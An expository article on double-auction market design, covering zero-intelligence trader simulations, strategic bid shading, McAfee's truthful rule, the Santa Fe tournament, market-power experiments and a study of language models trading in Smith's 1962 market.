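- The buyer at 1 bids less than *v*, and the seller asks no more than *v*, so the crowd gets the unit. The probability is *v* × *v* = *v*².
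- The quotes do not cross, and another round begins.

Since the rounds continue until there is a trade, only the relative odds of the first two endings matter. Expected efficiency is the surplus from each, weighted by those odds:

[(1 − *v*²)/2 + *v*² × *v*] / [(1 − *v*²)/2 + *v*²] = (1 − *v*² + 2*v*³) / (1 + *v*²)

At *v* = 0.5, the buyer with value 1 gets the unit 60 per cent of the time, so efficiency is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Efficiency is lowest, at about 0.79, near *v* = 0.6.

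Efficiency never falls further because displacement becomes more likely as it becomes less harmful. When *v* is 0.1, displacement would destroy nine tenths of the surplus, but it happens only 2 per cent of the time. When *v* is 0.9, it happens about 90 per cent of the time but destroys only a tenth of the surplus. This trade-off arises from the ranking of the bids, without any trader weighing a better price against the risk of missing out.

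Sunder, summarising the 1997 analysis, gives a minimum of 81 per cent. The small gap probably comes from a difference in the rules. In Gode and Sunder's version, quotes that fail to cross stay open, and a new quote counts only if it improves on the standing one. Once the buyer at 1 has bid more than *v*, nobody in the crowd can make a bid that counts. Under these rules, expected efficiency is 1 − *v*²(1 − *v*)/(1 − *v* + *v*²), which is lowest near *v* = 0.64, at 81 per cent.

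An unlimited number of extra-marginal traders is close to a worst case, and laboratory markets usually offer much less scope for inefficient trades. With one set of values and costs that Gode and Sunder took from an earlier experiment with people, efficiency would be 88 per cent even if every unit changed hands. Random traders with several units each reached 99.9 per cent. Efficiency fell to 98.1 per cent when the simulation gave each unit to a separate trader, which put all the extra-marginal units on offer from the start, and to 97.4 per cent when it added more extra-marginal traders. The last result is arguably the most impressive, because trading every unit in that market would have yielded only 56 per cent.

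### What each rule adds

The single-unit market also makes it possible to switch the rules on one at a time. These figures are expected efficiencies in per cent.

| Rule for allocating the unit | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.9 | Lowest for any *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer chosen by lot | 10 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Highest bid wins; the seller does not quote | 91 | 75 | 91 | 75 |
| The seller quotes too; fresh quotes each round | 98 | 80 | 91 | 79 |
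| Quotes stand until someone improves on them | 99 | 83 | 91 | 81 |
| As above, but crossing quotes trade at once | 95 | 75 | 91 | 74 |

**Best quote first, and binding quotes.** Giving the unit to the highest bidder instead of by lottery makes by far the biggest improvement, raising the minimum from 0 to 75 per cent. Sunder gives the same figures and credits the improvement to the two rules together, because neither has much effect alone. If winners could walk away, a buyer who valued the unit at 0.1 could bid 0.99 at no risk, and a high bid would no longer be evidence of a high value. If bids were binding but the unit went to whoever bid first, a crowd of *n* buyers would get it with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), as in a lottery.

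**Quotes from both sides.** When only buyers quote, the buyer at 1 can lose the unit to the crowd through a single low bid. When the seller quotes too, the crowd wins only if the seller also asks for *v* or less. At *v* = 0.1, this extra condition cuts the loss from 9 per cent to 2 per cent.

**The improvement requirement.** Making quotes stand until beaten adds at most a few points of efficiency in this market. It also narrows the spread as trading goes on, which should steady prices. A stricter requirement can reduce efficiency. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions through Pricing Policy*, simulated markets of ten buyers and ten sellers under a new improvement rule they devised. With random traders, price dispersion fell from 15.6 to 9.4 per cent, while efficiency fell from 95.7 to 93.3 per cent. With programs that learn from past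 quotes and trades, the same rule cut efficiency from 99.2 to 84.6 per cent, and results varied enormously from run to run. A rule that helps unskilled traders may therefore hinder skilled ones. A gentler change, setting each price at the average of the last four matched pairs of quotes, reduced the random traders' dispersion to 12.2 per cent and left efficiency unchanged, since it only moved money between the parties.

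Repeated rounds also raise efficiency. In a market with only one buyer, who values the good at 1, and one seller, whose cost is 0, a random bid meets a random ask half the time. If the auction ended after one round, expected efficiency would be 50 per cent, even though no other trader could displace either of them. A second round with fresh quotes would raise it to 75 per cent, and five rounds in total would raise it to 97 per cent. Sunder suggests that this may explain why double auctions do so much better than sealed-bid auctions that allow only one round.

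**Continuous or call clearing.** The last two rows of the table differ only in timing. In the fourth row the exchange waits until everyone has quoted in a round, as a call auction does. In the fifth, the traders take turns in random order and trade as soon as their quotes cross. A low ask can then go to someone in the crowd before the buyer at 1 has had a turn, and at *v* = 0.5 this costs 8 points of efficiency. Both Ladley and Sunder report the same trade-off from the 1997 study: collecting quotes before matching them raises efficiency but slows the discovery of prices. (Batching has also been proposed as a remedy for races between fast traders, which is a separate argument for it.)

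All of this assumes that the exchange applies its rules without mistakes. Sunder and Tan (2023), in *Institution vs. Behavior*, added random errors to the enforcement of four rules: the no-loss rule, price priority, the matching of bids with asks, and the order in which traders use up their units. For example, their software would sometimes match a bid of 50 with an ask of 55 and set the price at 52.50. In markets of 20 random buyers and 20 random sellers, results worsened gradually as the errors grew, and the damage was serious only when the errors were large.

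This is unsurprising, given that the buyers' values ranged from 230 to 800 and the equilibrium price was 500. An error of 20 per cent allows the buyer at 230 to bid at most 276, which is far too low to compete for most units. The buyer at 470 can bid up to 564, but if this buyer displaces the one at 530, the market loses only 60 out of a possible surplus of 3,300. The errors were also as likely to help a trader as to hurt one, so this result does not cover a trader who finds a weakness in the software and uses it every time.

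### Getting a second chance to quote

In Gode and Sunder's 1993 simulations, every trade cancelled all other open quotes, which they described as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) show in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* that the result depends on this rule. Their traders each wanted to buy or sell one unit, with values and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and came to the market in random order. In one version, each trade cleared the order book, and traders whose quotes were cancelled went back to the queue to draw new ones. In the other, quotes stayed in the book, so each trader quoted only once. Traders followed the no-loss rule in both versions.

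With 200 traders, average efficiency was 91 per cent when trades cleared the book and 50 per cent when they didn't. All 500 runs with clearing were more efficient than the best of the 500 without it. A seller with a cost of 0.1 who happens to ask 0.95 has almost no chance of finding a buyer, and without clearing that seller can never lower the ask.

| 200 random traders | Book cleared after each trade | Quotes stay in the book |
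|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 91.0% | 49.7% |
| Lost to missed trades | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| Lost to extra-marginal traders | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Average spread | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Keeping the quotes does narrow the spread by more than half, which gives extra-marginal traders less room to trade, and losses from displacement are smaller. Ladley describes an earlier simulation study by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz in which deeper order books also made prices steadier and spreads narrower. But for traders who cannot change their minds, these benefits are far smaller than the losses from missed trades.

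Gode and Sunder cleared the book after every trade, but clearing it after a random 70 per cent of trades was enough to keep average efficiency above 90 per cent. LiCalzi and colleagues also tried cancelling only the quotes that were far from the latest price. This did slightly better than clearing the whole book, reaching up to 92.3 per cent efficiency, and let traders keep more of the profit they would have made at the equilibrium price. Full clearing cancelled about 18 quotes for every trade, which real traders would be unlikely to accept.

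How much this damages the original claim depends on who is trading. People lower asks that attract no interest, so they don't need the exchange to cancel them. Random programs can't respond this way, so they rely on the clearing rule to remove old quotes and let them try again. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2008) found that learning raised efficiency sharply when quotes stayed in the book and lowered it slightly when trades cleared the book, which fits this reading. On most exchanges, quotes stay open until someone accepts or withdraws them, so traders have to revise bad quotes themselves. A trader too passive to do this would do far worse there than the 1993 results suggest.

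### A price ceiling that should make no difference

Experiments with people in the early 1980s found that a price ceiling just above the equilibrium, such as 47 when the equilibrium is 46.50, affected trading for a while, even though nobody needed to trade above it. Prices stayed below the equilibrium at first, and some of the sellers' profit went to the buyers. Once a market had settled, imposing a ceiling had no effect. The usual explanation was that ceilings changed people's bargaining strategies.

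Gode and Sunder's 2003 paper repeated the test with random traders, who have no strategies to change. The average price fell from 46.45 to 45.01. Buyers' profits rose from 101 to 139 per cent of what they would have earned at the equilibrium price, and sellers' profits fell from 99 to 61 per cent. Prices fell because the ceiling removed the high quotes and nothing replaced them. For example, if a buyer who values the good at 1 and a seller whose cost is 0 quote at random, their average price is 0.50. If the exchange rejects every quote above 0.80, the average falls to 0.40. The simulations reproduced five of the seven effects seen in experiments with people. The other two, a temporary overshoot after the ceiling was lifted and lasting differences in bargaining ability, require traders who have memories or who differ from one another.

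Efficiency barely changed in that market, but a ceiling can undermine the rule that gives priority to the best quote. Suppose one seller has a cost of 0 and two buyers have values of 1 and 0.4. Any price between 0.4 and 1 is an equilibrium price, so a ceiling of 0.4 still permits one. Random traders reach about 91 per cent efficiency with no ceiling, but about 55 per cent with a ceiling of 0.4 if the exchange rejects higher bids. The buyer with a value of 1 then submits a valid bid only 40 per cent of the time, while the other buyer's bids are always valid, so the buyer with the higher value is less likely to trade.

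If the exchange instead lowers excessive bids to 0.4 and accepts them, efficiency stays at about 91 per cent. Both versions enforce the same ceiling, and lawmakers might not realise they need to choose between them. A person whose bid was rejected would bid 0.4 next time, which is probably why efficiency in the human experiments stayed close to 100 per cent. Ceilings can also raise efficiency by keeping out sellers whose costs are too high. When the extra-marginal trader was a seller with a cost of 0.6, lowering the ceiling towards 0.6 raised efficiency from 91 per cent to nearly 100.

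### Trading two goods without fixed values

So far each trader has had a fixed value or cost for every unit. When people exchange one good for another, what they will give up depends on what they already have. Someone with 44 green chips and 9 red ones may give up several greens for a red, but will want better terms as their greens run out. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) tested random trading programs in such a market. Each program proposed random rates of exchange, but only ones that would leave it better off after a small trade. The market matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, those two programs swapped a little of each good, and every program quoted again based on its new holdings.

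In all four simulated economies, trading stopped only when no further swap could benefit both sides, apart from a small error due to the size of each trade. This outcome was at least as efficient as the result for a single good. The traders could keep adjusting their holdings, so an early trade at a poor rate did not prevent anyone from trading later. They ended near the competitive equilibrium but did not reach it. Many divisions of the goods leave no further gains from trade, and the competitive equilibrium is only one of them. Which one random traders reach depends on the path of their small trades.

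The same paper reports a single session in which 28 people walked around a room swapping chips for points. One group ended with 93 per cent of the points they would have earned in competitive equilibrium, and the other with 110 per cent. Twenty-six people gained, one broke even and one lost. The participants haggled privately rather than trading in a double auction, so the session offers little evidence about the matching rules.

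*Efficient allocations in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2021) studies traders who hold divisible assets and take part in repeated call auctions, always bidding exactly what a change in their holdings would be worth to them at that moment. Pennanen proves that their holdings converge to an allocation that everyone prefers to the starting point and that nobody can improve without making someone else worse off. The surplus still to be gained shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of auctions. These traders are more capable than random ones, because they always know what each asset is worth to them. They are also unusually honest in bidding those values, and Pennanen acknowledges that a trader who expects another auction may do better by waiting for a better price.

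## Strategic bidding, market power and rules that reward honest bids

Random traders never try to get a better price, but most real traders do. The matching rules rank people by their quotes, so a trader who understands the rules has a reason to misstate what the good is worth to them. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the three economists behind the 1975 proof about random proposals, showed in 1972 that this problem is general. In an exchange economy with a limited number of people, no set of rules can make honesty everyone's best choice, leave nobody worse off than if they had stayed away, and still achieve every gain from trade. The share of surplus lost depends heavily on the number of traders. With one buyer and one seller, it can easily be a sixth or more. With ten on each side, it can be well under one per cent.

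### One buyer and one seller

Suppose a seller owns an item and a single buyer may want it. Each knows only their own figure. Ideally, a trading rule would meet four conditions:

- the two trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost
- neither of them expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside has to put in money
- honesty is the best choice for each of them if the other is honest

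In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can meet all four. They assumed that the value and the cost are independent, that their possible ranges overlap, that any figure within each range can occur, and that both traders care only about expected profit. The result depends on the overlap, because if the buyer's value were always above 6 and the seller's cost always below 6, they could trade at 6 every time. It also depends on one person owning the whole item, because efficient rules exist for two partners who each own half.

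The theorem covers haggling over any number of rounds as well as sealed bids. An exchange could reproduce any result that two people reach by shading their offers if it asked for their true values and did the shading for them. So if no rule that rewards honest bids can meet the other three conditions, no other rule can meet them either.

Suppose that the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer submits one bid and the seller one ask, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between. If both were honest, every worthwhile trade would happen and the average surplus would be 1/6. But a buyer with a value of 0.9 who expects an honest seller does better to bid 0.6. This cuts the chance of a trade from 90 to 60 per cent, but it lowers the price enough to raise the buyer's expected profit from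 0.20 to 0.27.

The seller can reason in the same way. The two end up in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, if they quote as follows:

- bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. A buyer at 0.9 and a seller at 0.3 still trade, since the bid is 0.68 and the ask 0.45. A buyer at 0.6 and a seller at 0.4 bid 0.48 and ask 0.52, so they miss each other and lose a surplus of 0.2. A gain of size *d* has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average surplus is now

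∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

Shading bids prevents 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16 per cent of the possible surplus of 1/6, because the trades it prevents are the least valuable.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that, without outside money, no rule can do better than 84 per cent in this example. The same auction has many other equilibria, and some give much worse results. In one, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, so they never trade.

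Random traders under the no-loss rule avoid this problem because they keep making new quotes, which eventually produce every worthwhile trade. In the smallest possible market, strategic traders therefore do worse than random ones.

A mixture of honest and strategic traders might do even worse, presumably because the strategic ones hold out, hoping to meet an honest partner. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, studied a version in which each side has only two possible values. This breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, and full efficiency is sometimes possible. They proved that full efficiency becomes impossible once some traders quote their true values. In their experiment with people, however, efficiency was no lower when honest traders were present, so people may not exploit honesty as fully as the theory predicts.

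### Why more traders help

A buyer gains from bidding below their value only if their bid affects the price. In a large call auction this rarely happens, and rival quotes are so close together that even a slightly lower bid may lose the unit to someone else.

Suppose there are *m* buyers and *m* sellers, each with one unit to trade and a value or cost drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The exchange sets the highest price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) analysed this type of auction in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*. A seller who trades never sets the price under this rule, so sellers can do no better than ask their true cost. Buyers bid below their value, to the point where the gain from a slightly lower price balances the risk of losing the unit. In this example, each buyer bids *m*/(*m* + 1) times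 their value.

| Traders on each side | Bid from a buyer with value 0.90 | Surplus lost to shading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.3% |

Going from five traders a side to ten roughly halves the shading and cuts the loss to about a quarter. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, proved that this pattern holds in any equilibrium of their model. With *m* traders on each side, misreporting shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*, and the share of surplus lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*². The loss falls faster because less shading prevents fewer trades, and the trades it still prevents are worth less.

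The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares this with a price fixed in advance. Traders have no reason to lie under a fixed price, since their quotes can't change it. But the number of people willing to buy at that price will rarely equal the number willing to sell, and the resulting loss shrinks only as fast as 1/√*m*. With a hundred times as many traders, the loss would fall to a tenth under a fixed price and to a ten-thousandth in the double auction. A large market therefore does much better with the double auction, even though traders can influence its price a little.

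These results assume that traders' values are independent of one another. *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018) extends the work to values that tend to rise and fall together, and to goods whose worth to one trader depends on what others know. It finds that an equilibrium in which all buyers use one strategy and all sellers use another does not always exist.

Traders must also actually compete with one another. Ruijgrok (2012), in *A single-item continuous double auction game*, modelled a market with infinitely many buyers and sellers but only one unit to trade. Each trader chooses a quote in advance, the exchange calls on traders in random order, and the auction ends as soon as two quotes cross. When values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium quotes are the same as in the market with one buyer and one seller. The extra traders don't change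 how much anyone shades their quote, because most of them never get a turn. Real traders can revise their quotes, which should make competition stronger than in this model, but a trader with a thousand potential rivals may still face only one or two of them at the moment of trading.

### Paying for honesty

Shading works because a trader's quote can change the price they pay or receive. An exchange can prevent this most directly by charging each successful buyer the lowest bid that would still have won, and paying each successful seller the highest ask that would still have won. Economists call this the VCG double auction, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

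In the six-trader market (values 10, 8 and 5; costs 2, 4 and 7), the buyers at 10 and 8 would each pay 5, because if either bid less than that, the buyer at 5 would get the unit instead. The sellers at 2 and 4 would each receive 7. Every trader can safely bid honestly, and the market is 100 per cent efficient, but the exchange collects 10 and pays out 14. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) describes this deficit as a consequence of full efficiency, and compares the rule with others that avoid a deficit by giving up a trade.

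The best known of these is a rule that Preston McAfee published in 1992. It works as follows:

1. The exchange ranks the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high, and counts the pairs in which the bid is at least as high as the ask. Call this number *k*.
2. It takes the highest bid and the lowest ask that missed out, and averages them.
3. If the average lies between the ask and the bid of pair *k*, all *k* pairs trade at that price.
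4. If it does not, the exchange cancels pair *k*. The remaining buyers pay the bid of the cancelled buyer, the remaining sellers receive the ask of the cancelled seller, and the exchange keeps the difference.

In the six-trader market *k* is 2, and the quotes that missed out, 5 and 7, average 6. That lies between 4 and 8, so both worthwhile trades happen at 6 and efficiency is 100 per cent. The buyer at 8 cannot improve on this. A bid of 6.50 would leave the price at 6. If the buyer bid 5.50, 6 would no longer lie between 4 and the bid, so the exchange would cancel that buyer's trade and the buyer would lose a profit of 2. Overbidding doesn't help either. If the buyer at 5 bid 9, all three pairs would cross and nobody would be left to set a price, so the exchange would cancel the third pair. The overbidder would then pay 8 for a unit worth 5.

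If the third seller's cost is 12 instead of 7, the average of the excluded quotes is 8.50. This is above 8, so the exchange cancels the trade between the buyer at 8 and the seller at 4. The buyer at 10 pays 8, the seller at 2 receives 4, and the exchange keeps 4. The surplus is 8 instead of 12. If a new seller with a cost of 7 joined the market, the price would return to 6 and the cancelled trade would go ahead. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) discusses research on how many traders an exchange would have to add for a variant of McAfee's rule to beat the best possible result in the original market.

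A simpler version, called trade reduction, always cancels the last pair. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) shows that its surplus is at least 1 − 1/*k* of the maximum, where *k* is the number of worthwhile trades. That guarantees at least 90 per cent with ten worthwhile trades but nothing with one, because the rule cancels the only trade. For the same reason, McAfee's rule does not help a lone buyer and seller, the case in which shading does the most damage.

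In larger markets, the rule can lose more surplus than the dishonest bidding it prevents. With ten traders a side and figures drawn evenly from 0 to 1, trade reduction loses nearly 6 per cent of the surplus on average, and McAfee's full rule about 2 per cent. Shading in the ordinary call auction reduced the surplus by only 0.3 per cent, but that figure assumes that all the buyers know the range of values, work out how the others will bid, and choose the best response. Under McAfee's rule, a trader who knows nothing about the market can bid truthfully and be sure that no other bid would have done better. That could be worth the 2 per cent loss to people who would otherwise guess badly.

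Traders may object more to the money that the exchange keeps. Suppose nine buyers value an item at 10 and a tenth values it at 9.90, while nine sellers have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 0.10. With nobody left over to set a price, the exchange cancels the tenth trade. The other nine buyers pay 9.90 and the other nine sellers receive 0.10, so each trader gains 0.10. The nine trades create a surplus of 90, of which the exchange keeps 88.20. *SBBA* (2016) uses an example like this to argue for a rule under which all the money passes between the traders. A government running the auction might be happy to keep the revenue, but traders who could use another market would probably leave.

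### A program that waited

The equilibrium results describe traders who have worked out their best response to everyone else. Nobody has fully calculated that response for a continuous double auction, so the Santa Fe Institute held a contest to see which strategies did well. It offered $10,000 in prize money in its guide for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989). The tournaments began in March 1990, and computer programs played all the buyers and sellers.

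Rust, Miller and Palmer, in *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies*, compared 30 of the programs. Some predicted future prices statistically, some solved explicit optimisation problems, and some learned as they traded. A simple rule of thumb from the economist Todd Kaplan beat them all. His program did nothing for most of the session, then accepted the best offer available when the gap between the best bid and the best ask was small or time was running out.

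Suppose the buyer at 10 in the six-trader market waits while the others haggle, then takes the ask once the best bid is 5.50 and the best ask is 5.80. Bidding earlier would have risked paying 6.50 or 7 and shown the sellers that a buyer was keen. The buyer loses little by waiting as long as others haggle. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls this a "parasite strategy" because it relies on other traders to find a stable price.

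The parasite did the market little harm at first. In another report on the tournaments, Miller, Palmer and Rust found that prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and that efficiency was nearly 100 per cent. Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, put efficiency at about 97 per cent when the lowest-placed programs are left out. In a mixed field like this one, bad programs probably threatened efficiency more than greedy ones did.

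If all six traders wait for a narrow spread, however, nobody quotes and no spread forms. They all rush to trade at the close, knowing nothing about what the others will accept. If there is time for only one trade, the surplus is at most 8 out of 12. Simulations that vary the mix of programs confirm that both efficiency and price convergence depend on how many traders follow Kaplan's strategy. A strategy that beats the others can therefore make the market inefficient once everybody copies it, even though every trader still follows the no-loss rule.

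An exchange could respond by limiting what traders may do. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that simulated markets of "smart" traders became more efficient when the rules gave the traders less freedom. This is roughly the opposite of the lesson people drew from Gode and Sunder, whose traders were too simple to misuse any freedom they had. The obvious way to discourage waiting is to remove the advantage of quoting last. A call auction with sealed quotes does this because nobody sees the other quotes before the market clears. The shading problem would remain, but it shrinks as the number of traders grows.

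### Traders who could move the price

Most of the theory above assumes each trader buys or sells a single unit. A trader with several units can use market power by refusing to trade some of them to get a better price on the rest. Electricity companies can do this by keeping a plant idle.

Holt, Langan and Villamil (1986), in *Market Power in Oral Double Auctions*, were among the first to test this with people. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which two traders on one side could profit by withholding units, and nobody on the other side could profitably withhold in reply. Prices did not always converge to the competitive level, and they failed to converge most often when the participants had traded before.

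In *The Hayek Hypothesis in Experimental Auctions*, Davis and Williams (1991) ran twelve markets in which two of five sellers had market power. Some were double auctions, and in the others sellers posted prices that buyers could only accept or reject. Traders captured most of the possible gains under both sets of rules, but prices were generally above the competitive level. Strangely, strategic withholding did not seem to be the cause.

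In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, Kimbrough and Smyth (2018) had four buyers and four sellers, all students, trade several units each for cash. Every unit was worth $17.70 to any buyer and cost any seller $15.40, and each party to a trade also received a 25-cent commission. When buyers want more units than sellers have, the competitive price is $17.70 and the buyers earn only their commissions.

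In one version, buyers wanted 16 units and sellers had 11. Each buyer wanted four, so if one refused to buy anything, the rest would still want 12 and the price would not move. In another version, sellers had 15 units, so a buyer who gave up two would reduce demand to 14, less than the supply, and the competitive price would drop to $15.40. That buyer would earn $5.10 on two units instead of $1.00 on four. Kimbrough and Smyth also ran the mirror image, with more units for sale than buyers wanted. Each version had four sessions of five trading periods.

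| Side with spare units | Spare units | Everyone knows all values and costs | Average price minus competitive price, last period | Efficiency, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 5 | Yes | +$0.06 | 98.6% |
| Buyers | 1 | Yes | −$0.90 | 91.3% |
| Buyers | 1 | No | −$1.80 | 89.7% |
| Sellers | 5 | Yes | +$0.04 | 89.1% |
| Sellers | 1 | Yes | +$0.21 | 90.7% |

With five spare units, nobody had market power, and prices ended within a few cents of the competitive level, even though one side was earning almost nothing and everyone could see it. With one spare unit, prices moved to the advantage of the side with market power, especially when that side was the buyers. When buyers had power and values were private, all 269 trades took place below the competitive price. In two of those sessions, prices fell to the sellers' costs, as if there had been too many units for sale rather than too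 few.

Market power's effect on efficiency is less certain. Traders made fewer than the efficient number of trades in half of the periods with market power and a quarter of those without it. But efficiency was also below 90 per cent in the sessions where sellers had five spare units and no market power, mainly because of the early periods. With full information, only the markets with excess demand showed a statistically clear loss of efficiency from market power. As in the markets of Davis and Williams, market power mainly affected who got the money.

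Kimbrough and Smyth also had trouble finding anyone who used market power as the theory describes. A few participants traded far fewer units than chance would explain, but they did not get better prices. The session with the two heaviest withholders had prices closer to the competitive level than the other sessions of its kind. In theory, we should expect little withholding, because just before a period closes, a trader always does better to trade any unit that still earns a profit than to leave it untraded. Withholding can therefore raise a trader's profit only by changing prices in later periods.

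Another possible explanation lies in how buyers bid. Those with market power bid $1.60 less on average than those without it. They seem to have got better prices by opening low and holding out, as some language models also do, while still buying most of their units. Sellers with only 15 units to sell to buyers who want 16 can't be sure that another customer will come along, and that doubt may be enough to make them accept a lower price. This would also explain why the researchers found a price effect but so few missing trades.

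### The other side's right to quote

In a double auction, a single seller often has less power over prices than one might expect, given that one spare unit can move them by a dollar or more. *Antitrust* (Wellford 1993), a review for the US Federal Trade Commission, reports that markets with two sellers stayed competitive and that even a single seller usually failed to get the monopoly price. In one session with one seller and five buyers, the buyers bid low and refused some profitable purchases. The seller, who could not see how much they were willing to pay, cut the price until it reached the competitive level. Some single sellers kept prices above that level, but usually not as high as monopoly theory predicts.

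When sellers post take-it-or-leave-it prices, buyers can refuse but can't make a counter-offer that everyone sees. Wellford reports that monopoly theory predicts prices better under this rule. But in one set of experiments, single sellers earned on average only 35 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly should bring. Sellers did better when the experimenters replaced the human buyers with programs that bought whenever the price was below their value. Those programs followed the no-loss rule perfectly, but they never held out for a lower price, so the seller had no reason to offer one.

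The right to quote back therefore protects traders only if they are willing to use it. It works by letting buyers misrepresent what they want, which McAfee's rule is meant to make unnecessary.

McAfee's rule no longer ensures that honesty is a trader's best strategy once they have a second unit. In the six-trader market, suppose the units that cost 2 and 7 belong to the same seller. An honest seller sells the first for 6 and keeps the second. But the ask for the second unit helps to set the price. Raising that ask from 7 to 10 lifts the average of the losing bid and ask, and so the price of both trades, to 7.50. The seller earns an extra 1.50 by misquoting a unit that would not have sold anyway, and efficiency is still 100 per cent because both trades go ahead. Two separate sellers could do the same by agreement.

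Limiting each trader to one unit would remove the temptation only if the exchange could tell who owned what. Adding another independent seller with a cost of 7 would remove it without the exchange having to check ownership. The lowest rejected ask would then be 7 whatever the first seller did, so the price would stay at 6.

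## Language models as traders, and what they are told

People who trade for profit may hold out for a better price, but they usually give way before the market closes. Language models told to maximise profit sometimes don't. In one 2026 study, they haggled so slowly that many worthwhile trades never happened. In another, they traded well until the researchers revealed everyone's values and costs.

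### Smith's market with a model in every seat

Struski and colleagues reran the simplest of Smith's 1962 markets with language models in place of the 22 students. They kept Smith's values and costs, which give an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00, and his five rounds per session. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played ten sessions, trading only with copies of itself.

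A round lasted up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software randomly picked one agent that had not yet traded, showed it the best bid, the best ask and the history of earlier quotes, and invited it to quote. A new quote had to improve on the best one on its own side, and crossing quotes traded at once. The instructions forbade trading at a loss, but the exchange did not enforce that rule.

| Traders | Efficiency in rounds 1 to 5 (%) | Trades per round | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
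|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79, 86, 89, 89, 91 | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83, 70, 66, 58, 72 | 3.3 to 5.4 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47, 59, 56, 36, 67 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Smith's students | at least 67 in rounds 1 to 3, then 93, 100 | 5 to 7 | 11.8% | 3.5% |

The models' figures are averages over ten sessions, while the students' figures come from one session. The efficiency given for the students' rounds with five trades is a minimum.

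Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as the students had, but its prices in the last round were about as scattered as the students' had been in the first. Gemini did better in the first round than in any later one. GPT-5.4 never captured more than about two thirds of the possible surplus.

Missing trades explain only part of the loss. In this market, the best three trades would produce 80 per cent of the surplus, and the best four 93 per cent. In the third round, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 trades but reached only 56 per cent, and Gemini averaged 3.9 but reached only 66. The limits of 80 and 93 per cent would be somewhat lower if the number of trades varied a lot between sessions, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Some of the trades must have been made by the wrong traders. GPT-5.4 mini made about the right number of trades, so nearly all of its loss came from extra-marginal traders.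 Scattered prices make it easy for these traders to trade profitably. At $2.40, for example, the extra-marginal seller with a cost of $2.25 can make a profit.

### Closing a gap one cent at a time

The missing trades have a simple cause. In all three markets, most improvements to a quote were of exactly one cent.

With GPT-5.4, whichever side quoted second almost always opened at its own limit, a price that left it no profit. Suppose a seller opens by asking $3.00, and a buyer with a value of $2.25 bids $2.25. A seller with a cost of $1.00 could accept that bid and gain $1.25. Instead it asks $2.99, since a sale at that price would bring $1.99, and the next seller asks $2.98.

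The gap of 75 cents takes 75 of these steps to close. At the start, only nine sellers and four buyers can improve on the best quotes, so many turns go to agents that can do nothing. Even if nobody else passes, closing the gap uses about 130 of the 300 turns before anyone trades.

Each step seems sensible because the agent gives up only a cent of profit to be first in line. But any rival can move ahead by giving up another cent, and an agent gets only about 14 turns in a round. Kaplan's winning program in the Santa Fe tournaments also waited for a narrow spread, but it had the session's end time and traded before then. The language models were told that there was a cap on orders but not how large it was. They might have estimated the cap after the first round from the numbered history of quotes, but GPT-5.4 made its fewest trades in round 4.

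The models differed in how wide a bid-ask spread they would accept. Gemini accepted spreads of about 50 cents on average, while GPT-5.4 usually waited until the spread was almost zero. GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller. More than 90 per cent of its sellers' price improvements were one cent, but nearly 40 per cent of its buyers' were more than 25 cents. The buyers' impatience probably kept trades happening in this market, and it seems to have cost them money, since the average price was above $2.00 in every round. Supply and demand were symmetric, so the difference between buyers and sellers must have come from the model.

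Of the three models, only Gemini showed its reasoning. When it was about to cross the spread, words such as "waiting", "secure" and "guarantee" became more common in that reasoning, and ones such as "maximize" and "increment" became rarer. This fits the idea that it prioritized profit early on and completing a trade later, although the written reasoning may not reflect what caused the decision.

### Would more time help?

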